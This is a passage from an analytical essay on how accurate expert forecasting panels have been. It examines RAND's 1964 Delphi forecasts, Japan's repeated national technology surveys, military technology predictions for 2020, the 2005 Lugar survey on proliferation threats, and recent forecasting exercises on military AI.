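The missile-defence forecast was wrong by a wide margin. In a June 1984 test, a US interceptor destroyed a dummy warhead by direct collision for the first time, but this was still far from an effective defence. The interceptors that the United States has deployed since 2004 have hit their targets in only a little more than half of their tests. A treaty limited missile defences from 1972, which explains part of the delay, but the engineering was also much harder than the panel expected. The energy-beam forecast was also wrong. A laser on a US aircraft shot down a ballistic missile in a 2010 test, ten years after the deadline, and the Pentagon cancelled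 the programme the following year.

None of the 32 items describes stealth aircraft or satellite navigation, both of which changed warfare before 2000. Gordon and Helmer had warned that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and would mostly put dates on developments that people could already foresee. A hit rate does not count such omissions because it includes only the forecasts that were made.

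### The probability of a major war

The war-prevention panel estimated the chance of another major war twice, in June 1963 and January 1964. Gordon and Helmer give the panel's median estimate for the next ten years as 10%. For the next 25 years, they give 25% in the summary and 20% later in the report.

The two 25-year figures, 25% and 20%, almost certainly come from different rounds. Gordon and Helmer write that the estimates fell between June and January, but the ten-year median stayed at 10%, so much of the fall must have been in the 25-year median. That makes 25% the June figure and 20% the January one. This is an inference, because their charts do not label the values. If it is right, the summary pairs the final ten-year estimate with the 25-year estimate from June, which had since been revised.

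The difference affects what the panel seemed to believe about the more distant future. A constant risk of 10% per decade adds up to about 23% over 25 years:

$$1 - 0.9^{2.5} \approx 0.23$$

The June figure of 25% is close to this. The January figure implies that the risk would fall to about 7.5% per decade after the first ten years. None of the experts who answered both times had raised their ten-year estimate. Gordon and Helmer thought events in the intervening seven months had reassured the experts. The two don't name any events, but in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

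No world war broke out in the following 25 years, but this doesn't show that 10% or 20% was too high. The probability of ten years without a world war was 90% if the risk over that period was 10%, and 99% if the risk was 1%. Ten such years are therefore only 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate, so they provide hardly any evidence for either.

With a constant risk of 10% per decade, the chance of going six decades without a world war is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The absence of one since 1964 is therefore compatible with the panel's 10%, though it is good evidence against a risk of 50% per decade.

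The wording is also a problem, because the questionnaire used the phrase "another major war", while Gordon and Helmer's description of 1984 refers to a third world war. The Vietnam War and the Iran-Iraq War were major by most ordinary standards. If either counts, the event happened within 25 years.

The panel also estimated how a major war might start. It gave 45% to the escalation of a political crisis, 37% to the escalation of a smaller war, 11% to inadvertence and 7% to a surprise attack without an obvious crisis. These percentages assume that a major war happens, and none has, so there is no outcome to compare them with.

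Gordon and Helmer report that the panel's median probability of war within ten years would drop by 75% if governments pursued the measures each expert favoured. A reader could easily mistake this for the view of the whole panel, but the typical expert reduced their own estimate by only 25%. Both figures can be correct because the median reflects only the middle estimate. Suppose three experts lower their estimates from 2% to 1.5%, from 10% to 2.5% and from 20% to 15%. The panel median falls by 75%, although two of the three experts reduced their estimates by only 25%.

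### World population

Population is the easiest subject to check because the outcome is a number. The panel forecast 4.3 billion people for 1984 and 5.1 billion for 2000, provided there was no world war. Both figures were too low, as the table shows. The last column projects the report's 1963 population of about 3.1 billion forward at 2% a year, roughly the growth rate of the early 1960s.

| Year | Panel median | Current United Nations estimate | Constant 2% growth |
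|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 4.3 billion | About 4.8 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.15 billion | 6.45 billion |

The panel's forecasts of world population were about 10% too low for 1984 and 17% too low for 2000. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but the world reached that number around 1988. A forecast that assumed a constant growth rate would have been 2% too low for 1984 and 5% too high for 2000.

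Gordon and Helmer had enough information to notice the problem, because their own chart showed the panel's whole quartile range below the extrapolation. They asked the experts for their reasons. The experts expected birth control to spread, though they disagreed about how fast. They also thought food shortages would limit the fall in death rates, and a minority predicted famine. Food production actually grew faster than population over the rest of the century.

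The other panels had already given some reason to doubt the food argument. The science panel expected synthetic protein and large-scale ocean farming, while the automation panel thought an effective worldwide system for distributing food was unlikely until well into the 21st century. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the population forecast would have survived another round or two in which the experts examined one another's reasons.

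Over a longer period, the panel's reasoning looks better. It expected population growth to level off, which surprised Gordon and Helmer, and the growth rate has fallen a long way since the 1960s, though later than the panel thought. For 2100, the report suggests a population of around eight billion, which the world passed in 2022. Bauman counts this as an error of about 80 years, although Gordon and Helmer had said that their picture of 2100 was not a prediction. Assuming constant growth of 2% would be far less accurate in the long run, since it gives more than 17 billion people in 2050, when the United Nations expects fewer than ten billion.

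## The record of Japan's surveys and other technology panels

Japan has the longest series of national technology forecasts that anyone has checked against outcomes. Work on the first large Delphi survey began in 1969, the government published it in 1971, and a new survey has followed about every five years (Cuhls 2016). The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, took over with the fifth survey in 1992. The first five surveys each covered between 644 and 1,149 topics and drew between 1,316 and 2,482 replies. The experts answered in two rounds and looked about 30 years ahead.

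The Japanese surveys are much better evidence than the 1964 RAND study. Expert groups have assessed the topics survey by survey, so readers don't have to rely on someone's choice of memorable successes. Many topics also return in later surveys, so readers can see whether a technology gets any closer over time. It is also fair to judge the early surveys as forecasts. Cuhls notes that Japanese originally used one word, *yosoku*, for both forecasting and foresight, the broader practice of exploring possible futures.

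The topics are not independent tests, though. NISTEP took 380 of the sixth survey's 1,072 topics unchanged from the fifth and modified another 233, so one long-delayed technology can count as several failures. Since 1992 NISTEP has been responsible for both the surveys and the assessments, and the assessments do not compare the panels' forecasts with those of a simpler method.

### What the 70% figure counts

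Yokoo reports the best-known result, that around 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. This figure does not account for timing and combines full and partial successes. The next table shows full and partial successes separately, about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics in survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
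| First (1971) | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of these percentages come from a chart in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*. The second row instead uses NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), because the chart almost certainly contains an error. The chart gives 63% partly realised and 16% not realised for the second survey. NISTEP's report counted 114 topics as realised, 232 as partly realised and 203 as unrealised, or 21%, 42% and 37%. The chart seems to give the sum of the first two percentages, 63%, as the partly realised share alone.

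By the fifth survey, partial successes outnumbered full ones by almost six to one, so the headline figure depends heavily on what "partly" means. NISTEP used the label when at least one of a topic's several parts had happened, when some of a stated requirement had been met, or when the wording was open to interpretation. Its 1996 list of topics "realized early" shows how loosely a topic could be counted as realized. One is "external fertilization, ectogenesis, or artificial womb", which the first survey had expected in 2001 or later. Doctors had achieved external fertilization by 1978, but nobody has brought a human baby to term in an artificial womb. Another is the collection of data by probes around Uranus, Neptune and Pluto and outside the solar system, although no spacecraft reached Pluto until 2015.

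The drop in full realisation from 28% to 10% may partly reflect a change in the questions rather than a decline in accuracy. The Institute for Future Engineering classed 24% of the first survey's topics as short-term, compared with 2% of the fifth's. In the first survey, topics with early dates were fully realised roughly 20 percentage points more often than the rest, so losing nearly all of them would lower the total by about five points.

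The share of topics about explaining a phenomenon or about the widespread use of a technology also rose in the later surveys, from 20% to 33%. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often answer "partly". Even if every added topic had replaced one that was certain to be a full success, this change would account for only 13 of the 18 points, and the true effect must be much smaller. The rest may reflect a real decline or stricter assessors.

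Assessors differ on which topics have been realised. The share of the first survey's topics judged fully realised was 28% at the earlier assessment but 26% when NISTEP repeated the exercise in 1996, although technologies seldom stop existing. NISTEP adds in the fifth survey's favour that the survey's few fully realised topics were ones the experts had rated as highly important.

The Institute for Future Engineering's newer *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) used a more careful method and also found that about 70% of 1,596 topics had come true at least in part. Researchers looked for press releases and news reports showing that each topic had come true. They sent unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and specialists in each field then reviewed the verdicts.

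The 70% figure pools 1,596 topics from three surveys, so it is not necessarily the success rate of each one. Of these topics, 1,065 come from the seventh survey, published in 2001, and 384 appeared only in the sixth. The other 147 come from the fifth survey, and the researchers included them because earlier assessors had judged them unrealised. The rate for the sixth and seventh surveys combined is between about 67% and 77%, depending on how many of those 147 had since come true.

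### Whether the dates were right

NISTEP's 1997 report sorts the topics of the first two surveys by forecast date, which allows a rough test of how accurate those dates were. The table shows the topics' status in 1996, with some of the original date ranges merged.

| Forecast date | First survey: topics | Fully realised | At least partly | Second survey: topics | Fully realised | At least partly |
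|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 or earlier | 241 | 38% | 77% | 15 | 40% | 87% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% | 217 | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% | 239 | 16% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% | 130 | 7% | 30% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% | 55 | 2% | 18% |

The row for 1991–1995 gives the fairest test, because the assessors checked those topics only one to five years after their forecast dates. If the panels were well calibrated, half of the topics or slightly more should have come true by 1996. Of the 314 topics in that row across both surveys, about half had come true at least in part, but only one in seven in full.

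The experts therefore look well calibrated if partial realisation counts as success, and far too optimistic if it doesn't. Counting each partial success as half a point would give a score of about 32%, still well below 50%. Even by 1996, at least 11 years after their forecast dates, only 38% of the 256 topics due by 1985 had come true in full.

Topics that a large minority of respondents said would never happen were less likely to be realised. In the first survey, at least 30% of respondents gave this answer for 72 topics, and 81% of those topics were still unrealised in 1996, compared with 42% of all topics. In the second survey, 90% of the 20 such topics were unrealised, compared with 47% of all topics. The median forecast date does not show how many respondents thought a topic would never happen.

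Importance ratings were a better guide to partial realisation than to full realisation. In the first survey, 78% of the topics that the experts rated most important came true at least in part, compared with 32% of those rated least important. For full realisation, the figures were 24% and 16%. Governments and companies may have put more money into the important topics, which would produce some progress on most of them without completing many.

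### Fields and reasons for failure

Success rates differed widely between fields. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is the share of assessed topics that had fully come true by 1996, and the second also includes those that had partly come true.

| Field | First survey: topics | Full / at least partly | Second survey: topics | Full / at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medical care | 83 | 19% / 82% | 41 | 17% / 83% |
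| Information | 105 | 34% / 65% | 53 | 42% / 64% |
| Space | 23 | 35% / 57% | 18 | 44% / 94% |
| Transport | 20 | 10% / 25% | 20 | 5% / 40% |
| Energy | 24 | 13% / 25% | 21 | 14% / 24% |

Health does well only on the lenient measure. In the first survey, 52 of its 68 successes were partial. Information technology has fewer successes than health but many more complete ones. Transport and energy do badly on both measures. Yokoo finds the same broad pattern across all five surveys.

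The 94% for space is misleading. NISTEP counted topics with forecast dates after 1996 as successes if they had already come true, and left them out otherwise. This rule removed 14 of the second survey's 32 space topics. Counting all 32 would give a rate of 53%, but that is too harsh because the 14 were not yet due. Across all fields, the rule made little difference. Counting only topics due by 1995 gives 64% at least partly realised for the first survey and 63% for the second, the same as NISTEP's own figures.

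Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, and in medicine it explained more than three-quarters of the unrealised topics. In other fields, the experts often misjudged things outside their own subjects. The organisers drew up the second survey soon after the 1973 oil crisis, when Japan urgently wanted to replace imported oil, so they included many alternative fuels, such as liquefied coal. Oil prices later settled, and the alternatives cost too much. A single wrong assumption about the oil price could spoil a whole group of forecasts. Several nuclear topics failed for social reasons.

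Cost was also a bigger obstacle in transport than in most other fields. It held back small non-polluting cars, from the first survey, and large hovercraft and hydrofoils for long coastal routes, from the second.

In communications and electronics, a rival technology often provided the predicted service first. The 1992 survey forecast that car navigation based on a fibre-optic gyrocompass would be widespread by 2004, but drivers got satellite navigation instead. The 1987 survey expected people to subscribe to electronic newspapers, broadcast as scrambled signals, by 2001. Yokoo attributes that failure to low demand, although by 2001 many people were reading newspapers on the web. In both cases, as with the ISDN network, the experts foresaw the service but named the wrong technology for providing it.

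### A stricter test on transport

The most detailed outside check found a much lower success rate. *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues, 2026) examined 647 observations on 167 transport topics from the Japanese surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. The topics ranged from high-speed rail to self-driving vehicles. About 25% of the forecasts were accurate, according to *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, HSE University in Russia. Forecasts for aviation and rail were the least accurate.

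Part of the gap between 70% and 25% reflects the choice of field, because transport was one of the weakest fields in the official assessments. In the first two surveys, NISTEP's assessors found that 13 of 40 transport topics, or 33%, had come true at least in part, compared with about 63% of all topics. If later transport topics were about as difficult, the choice of field explains about 30 of the 45 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it rests on 40 topics from older surveys.

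The scoring rule probably explains some of the rest. HSE University describes the other three-quarters of forecasts as not realised, but its summary doesn't say how technologies that arrived late or only in part were scored. Both rounds of a Delphi survey ask about the same topics, so scoring based only on whether a technology now exists should give both rounds the same result. The researchers found 26.4% accuracy in the first round and 23.4% in the second, which suggests that the forecast date affected the scoring.

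If the 25% counts only technologies that arrived by their forecast year, it should be compared with the 50% expected of a well-calibrated panel, not the official 70%. In that case, the transport experts were clearly too optimistic about dates.

The timing of the checks cannot by itself explain the low score. The three surveys were about 24 to 33 years old by the mid-2020s, while the official table shows results after about 20 years. The extra time should have raised the success rate, unless technologies that arrived late counted as failures.

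The number of observations also exaggerates the size of the study, because each topic appears about four times on average, and if a technology never arrives, every forecast of its arrival is wrong. The journal has since published a correction to the paper (listed in the economics index RePEc), and anyone who needs the exact percentages should consult that correction.

The researchers also found that accuracy was lowest for technologies in the middle stages of development, when companies first put them into use or make early improvements. Forecasts about early research and the spread of established technologies were more accurate. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that technologies in the middle stages often fail for economic reasons, and that experts struggle to tell which of several similar solutions will succeed. He cites the success of battery-electric cars over hydrogen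 ones. This fits the official finding that cost was an unusually common obstacle in transport.

The lower score in the second round is weaker evidence, because a difference of three percentage points amounts to only about ten forecasts if the two rounds contributed about equally to the 647 observations. Researchers also disagree about whether experts' opinions converge in second rounds. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, found that opinions usually became more varied in five national surveys, while Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that they converged, especially on dates.

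### Smaller checks elsewhere

Few other panels have had a comparable check. The most favourable result comes from Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), who revisited a mental-health Delphi after about 30 years and judged 13 of its 18 forecasts (72%) correct. With so few forecasts, the result is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 50% to nearly 90%. Mental-health forecasts may also be easier or harder than forecasts about machines, and there is no score from another method for comparison.

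Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, reached a much more negative verdict on a 1969 Delphi after asking the original contributors to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This admission is more convincing because people usually have a reason to defend their old forecasts. But only about eight years had passed, so the review tested the near-term forecasts, and a disappointed group may remember a project as worse than it was.

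Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, compared a foresight exercise on medical devices with what the technology could do five years later. They found that the experts had backed some technologies that did not deliver and overlooked others that did. Apreda and colleagues argue that the experts did not consistently think about the job a device does (its function) rather than a particular design. The Japanese forecast about gyrocompasses in cars went wrong in much the same way. The study looks closely at particular cases in one industry, so it is more useful for explaining errors than for measuring their frequency.

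### Which way the errors lean

Most of the evidence suggests that panels expect complete, working technologies too early. The clearest examples are topics repeated across the Japanese surveys. In 1977, experts expected a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In the next three surveys, the expected date moved to around 2000, then 2002–2005, then 2007–2011. In the ninth survey, carried out in 2009 and 2010, experts expected a suitable drug by 2023, 30 years later than the date forecast in 1977, and general clinical use by 2032.

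The forecast date for large solar panels made of amorphous silicon, a cheap non-crystalline material, also moved later. Respondents to the 1987 survey expected panels with an efficiency above 20% to be in practical use by 1998. In the 1992 survey the date was 2004, and in the 1997 survey it was 2011. By the ninth survey, the organisers had stopped specifying the material.

Repeated topics exaggerate the delays, because organisers have less reason to ask again about a technology that has already arrived. But the delays extended beyond a few well-known cases. Many forecasts about materials in the sixth survey were at least five years later than the matching forecasts in the fifth. The two surveys were about five years apart, so the experts judged those technologies to be no closer than before. NISTEP concluded that researchers had learned how hard the work was once they started it.

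Experts also seem to become slightly less optimistic when they reconsider. Yokoo and Koshiba found that the forecast dates for around 20% of topics in the tenth survey moved later when the organisers repeated the question.

Biology is the main exception. In the 1992 survey, 46 life-science topics had forecast dates after 2010, but assessors judged that 29 of them had come true at least in part by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two such topics had. Yokoo suspects that experts habitually assume anything in the life sciences will take a long time.

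Even this exception depends on counting partial success. In the first two surveys, 269 topics had forecast dates of 1996 or later. By 1996, about 26% of them had come true at least in part, but only about 6% in full.

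## The record on weapons, war and military AI

The Japanese surveys dealt mostly with civilian technology. Armed forces have to look at least as far ahead, because a major weapon can take about 20 years to develop and the science behind it another ten. Kott and Perconti report the most encouraging score for such long forecasts. They checked 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found an average score of 0.76 out of 1. None of the statements came from a Delphi panel, and the figure is probably too high.

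### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

The statements came from five sources: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, documents from a US Army project on future war, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti left out purely naval and air technologies, as well as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The ten Army assessors marked only the statements in their own fields and gave 637 marks, about eight per statement. Where the marks differed, Kott and Perconti chose one final score, giving extra weight to the assessors they thought knew most.

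By these final scores, 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were at least half true, and 59 (73%) were more than half true. Average scores varied a lot by type of technology.

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
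| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 statements about information, in the first three rows, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the other 43, which are about physical effects. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap if the statements were independent, but many overlap. For example, several command-and-control statements are versions of the idea that a network would give commanders a shared live picture of the battlefield.

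The gap is still believable because it appears elsewhere. Albright's panel judged that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributes this to computing already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. Information topics also did well in the early Japanese surveys.

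The overall average of 0.76 deserves less trust. Some of the statements were easy, such as the forecasts that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield and that they would scout with drones, as Israel had already done in Lebanon in 1982. Kott and Perconti did not compare the writers with a simple baseline, so nobody knows how many of the 81 statements an ordinary officer would have got right.

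The list also contains opposing forecasts. The novel has an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. Such a pair scores about half almost regardless of what happens, so its score doesn't measure the group's foresight.

Kott and Perconti's editing may have raised the score too. They dropped statements that were too vague to assess, such as one about the "growing role of information". They also removed caveats, so a writer got full credit when something described as possible came true. O'Hanlon, the source of 33 forecasts, had discussed the uncertainties at length.

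The study judged forecasts of new weapons generously, counting experimental use as success. A forecast could therefore be rated "entirely true" even if the weapon was unreliable. Six of the eight assessors who marked the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew gave it that rating. Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, would meet the standard because Russian forces tried it in Syria in 2018, although its operators repeatedly lost contact with it.

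Kott and Perconti published their scores in 2018, two years before the deadline. Some technologies still had time to arrive, so the scores slightly understate the accuracy of forecasts that something would exist and slightly overstate the accuracy of forecasts that it would not.

The assessors' employer is a further concern. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, and they conclude that long-range forecasts can help managers choose what research to fund. Nothing suggests that the assessors marked dishonestly. But under Kott and Perconti's third measure, a statement was correct if it pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still attracting money. By this measure 89% of the statements were correct, but an army can help make a forecast correct by continuing to fund the research.

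Kott and Perconti contrast their result with that of Fye and colleagues, who found only 14% of forecasts correct at horizons of 11 years or more. Most of the difference may come from the scoring rules, because Fye and colleagues counted very early arrivals as misses and Kott and Perconti did not. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, and they consider this a much more serious limitation than the disagreements among assessors.

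### The shortage of checked security panels

Very little public evidence shows how accurate Delphi panels are on defence. Kott and Perconti reviewed earlier work and found perhaps two studies with accuracy data for horizons over 25 years, one on mental health care and one on technology in general. RAND's 1964 panels on weapons and war are therefore among the few defence Delphis whose forecasts outsiders can check, and only a handful of those forecasts can be clearly judged right or wrong.

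Organisers of security panels may also be more interested in agreement than in prediction. *Assessing the bioweapons threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) examined whether experts agreed about the risk, at a time when the US government had paused funding for some influenza research. Knowing whether experts agree is useful to a government choosing a policy, but it cannot show whether their shared view is right.

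### The Lugar survey

A one-round survey is a better-documented test of expert opinion on war and terrorism. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the answers of the 85 who replied, including a former director of the CIA and several former ambassadors. The respondents never saw one another's answers, so this was not a Delphi.

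Lugar asked for the probability of four kinds of attack. The nuclear question covered an attack by anyone, anywhere in the world, while the others covered only major terrorist attacks.

| Attack | Five years: median | Five years: mean | Ten years: median | Ten years: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
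| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The ten-year forecast period ended in early 2015. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports no attack of any of the four kinds since the survey. For chemical weapons, this is true only if the count is limited to terrorist attacks, because Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in 2013.

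As with the 1964 panel's estimate for a major war, the absence of a nuclear attack says little about whether 20% was a good estimate. A quiet decade had an 80% chance if the true risk was 20%, and a 95% chance if it was 5%. Someone who considered the two figures equally plausible in 2005 should have moved only slightly towards the lower one by 2015:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%$$

Only the four respondents who had answered 100% were plainly wrong. A 10% forecast can be valid without an attack, because it implies a 90% chance that none will happen. People often draw stronger conclusions from a non-event. A 2009 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear weapons, suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

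Booker and colleagues are also too harsh when they judge the experts partly by how few of them answered 0%. Nobody in 2005 had good reason to be certain that there would be no attack. In a more useful calculation, they treat the spread of answers as a starting belief and update it on the years that passed without an attack, which lowers the average ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, because Lugar did not set out to build a scientific sample.

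The higher the probability a forecast gives an event, the more it counts against the forecast if the event doesn't happen. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressional hearing that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was about 20%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that the same risk every year would add up to nearly 90% over ten years. There would then be only an 11% chance of a decade without an explosion, so such a decade would be strong evidence against a constant 20% annual risk. Garwin's estimate, however, covered only the next year.

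Taking the four kinds of attack together also gives a somewhat stronger test of the Lugar survey. Lugar put the combined risk as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from, but multiplying the medians comes close. For ten years, the chance of avoiding all four attacks is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.85 \times 0.6 \approx 0.33$$

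That leaves a 67% risk of at least one attack, and the same calculation for five years gives 48%. The calculation assumes that the four risks are independent, but Lugar said they were not. If they tend to rise and fall together, the combined risk is lower, which would explain the words "as high as".

By this calculation, the quiet decade had about a one-in-three chance. Someone who put the combined risk at 10% would have given it a 90% chance, nearly three times as high. This is mild evidence that the respondents overestimated the danger.

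The respondents did worse at forecasting how many countries would join the existing nuclear powers. Their median forecasts were two within five years, four within ten and six within 20. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and no other country had joined by early 2025. Only eight of the 77 people who gave a ten-year forecast expected fewer than two new nuclear states, as did only three of the 63 who gave a 20-year forecast.

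The experts clearly got this question wrong, although Lugar had called their five- and ten-year answers "extremely consistent". They agreed far less on the chance of a nuclear attack. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and Scouras concludes in *Framing the Questions* that they had no consensus.

The wide spread also affects the Brier scores for the ten-year nuclear question. Since no attack happened, each person's score is the square of their answer. The median answer was 20%, so at least half of the respondents scored 0.04 or better. A minority of very high answers made the average score worse. The mean answer was 29.2%, and Scouras puts the standard deviation at about 26 percentage points, so the average individual score was about 0.292² + 0.26² = 0.15. Someone who answered 0% without thinking would have got a perfect score, so this one outcome cannot show whether a good score came from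 knowledge or from a habit of giving low numbers.

Some of the answers may not have been real estimates. Thirteen of the 79 people who answered the ten-year nuclear question gave a figure between 50% and 59%, compared with one in each neighbouring band. Booker and colleagues suspect that many answered exactly 50%. People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" to mean they don't know, and such answers pull the mean up more than the median.

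Secondhand accounts of the survey often overstated its results. Lugar had warned that it was not a scientific poll, but most of the 119 documents that Booker and colleagues found citing it included no such caution. The appendix on uses of the survey in Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) lists a headline from the environmental group Bellona that gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act within ten years, which was the combined figure for all four kinds of attack. Another author quoted 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question had covered the whole world.

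### Obstacles specific to security

The respondents' careers may have influenced their answers. When the survey came out, the journalist Carl Bialik argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that arms experts naturally overstate risk, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and may bring them funding. The answers on spending fit this suspicion. Of the 84 who answered, 66 said their country spent too little on stopping the spread of these weapons, and none said too much. About a third of all respondents gave top priority to the disarmament programme that Lugar had helped to create, or to one of its aims.

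This does not prove that anyone exaggerated. Someone who sincerely believes the danger is great will want more spending, and may have entered the field for that reason. Either way, a panel drawn from one profession is likely to contain too few people who think the danger is small. Anonymous answers do not solve this, since the experts keep the same jobs and beliefs.

Secrecy makes forecasts harder to score as well as harder to make. Kott and Perconti excluded some technologies because public sources did not show whether they existed. For the rest, they told their assessors to rely on public information, even when the assessors knew from their own work that it was too optimistic or out of date. An outsider could not repeat the exercise with better information.

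Military AI makes this harder, because much of the public information comes from the companies that sell it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, had to infer the likely uses of some systems because armed forces keep the details secret. They describe a facial recognition system that Clearview AI makes and has offered to Ukraine, though its reliability remains unclear. A forecast that armies would have reliable facial recognition by a given year might be judged correct on the company's word, even if an independent test would show that the system was unreliable.

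The term "military AI" is too broad for a single forecast. Wood and colleagues apply it to software that sorts intelligence, recommends targets, steers drone swarms, plans supplies or handles paperwork. An item such as "armies will depend on AI by 2030" could already be true of one use and decades early for another.

An opponent can also make a working weapon useless. Russian jamming greatly reduced the accuracy of some US satellite-guided shells in Ukraine, although the shells had passed their tests and worked well earlier in the war. Kott and Perconti's readiness test does not cover such countermeasures, so a high score is weak evidence of which side a technology will favour.

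The gravest events are so rare that there are almost no outcomes against which to score forecasts. Booker notes in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that expert opinion may for long periods be the only source of information about the failure of nuclear deterrence. Near misses can also take decades to become known. Scouras recalls that outsiders learned only in 2002 how close a Soviet submarine may have come to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Someone scoring forecasts in 1972 would therefore have recorded a decade without nuclear war, unaware of how dangerous that incident had been.

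One remedy is to ask about smaller events that happen more often, as US intelligence agencies did in the forecasting tournament they funded in the 2010s. The difficulty is choosing small events that are relevant to the large question.

### Current exercises on military AI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried this approach in a campaign about the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. The campaign began on 16 August 2021, according to the blog of CSET Foretell, CSET's forecasting website. The RAND Forecasting Initiative now hosts it.

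Page (2021) explains in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* that crowds can forecast well-defined questions accurately, but policymakers usually care about larger questions that nobody can score directly. CSET therefore interviewed people with a professional interest in the subject and used their answers to break the large question into measurable parts. The interviewees and the website's forecasters then forecast those parts.

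The campaign page, *What is the future of the DoD-Silicon Valley relationship?*, names 19 stakeholders and mentions three anonymous ones. They included current and former defence officials and employees of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and the weapons company Anduril. Many had an interest in the outcome, so the wider crowd was a useful check. The stakeholders said whether they expected the relationship to improve over the next five years. CSET used the interviews to identify two measures of the relationship, six factors that would shape it and 19 metrics that people could forecast.

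Forecasts of those 19 metrics can be scored. The large question is harder to score because the stakeholders disagreed about whether changes in some of the factors would help or harm the relationship. A forecaster could predict such a metric exactly and still not know whether relations had improved.

The five-year outlook ended in August 2026. The campaign page compares the stakeholders' forecasts with the crowd's but does not give outcomes, so it does not show how accurate either group was. Before the campaign began, CSET Foretell had analysed 16 resolved questions about other metrics and found encouraging early results for the crowd. Those results do not establish the accuracy of the campaign's forecasts, especially the stakeholders'.

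The other exercise, *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025), lists 12 issues raised by the military use of AI to improve human performance. The panel had finished its main work at a workshop in Boston in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT.

Thirty-three people from eight countries took part, 26 of them from the humanities and social sciences. They proposed 62 issues and anonymously scored each one from 0 to 1,000 for a mixture of plausibility, novelty and impact. Twenty of the participants then met to discuss a shortlist and scored it again. Like a Delphi, the procedure used anonymous scores and a second round, but the participants argued face to face between rounds and were not trying to reach agreement.

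The scores are not probabilities. An issue could rank highly because it was new or alarming, even if the panel thought it fairly unlikely, and a development that everyone expected could lose marks for lack of novelty.

Hereth and colleagues sorted the 12 issues into three periods: within five years, five to ten years, and more than ten years. The first period includes AI decision support for commanders and adequate training for people who work with AI. The second includes AI used to select recruits, which some participants said was already happening. They placed it there because they expected its effects to grow.

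None of the 12 issues has a test, so none can be judged right or wrong. "Adequate training", for example, is a need rather than an event, and armies could meet it, ignore it or disagree about what it means. If the periods start at the workshop, the first ends in June 2027, and most of it had passed before the list appeared in print.

The panel could have turned one of these issues into a forecast by estimating the probability that, by June 2027, at least three NATO armies would require officers to pass a course on AI decision aids before using them in operations. Someone would also have had to define "decision aid" and check whether each army publishes its training rules.

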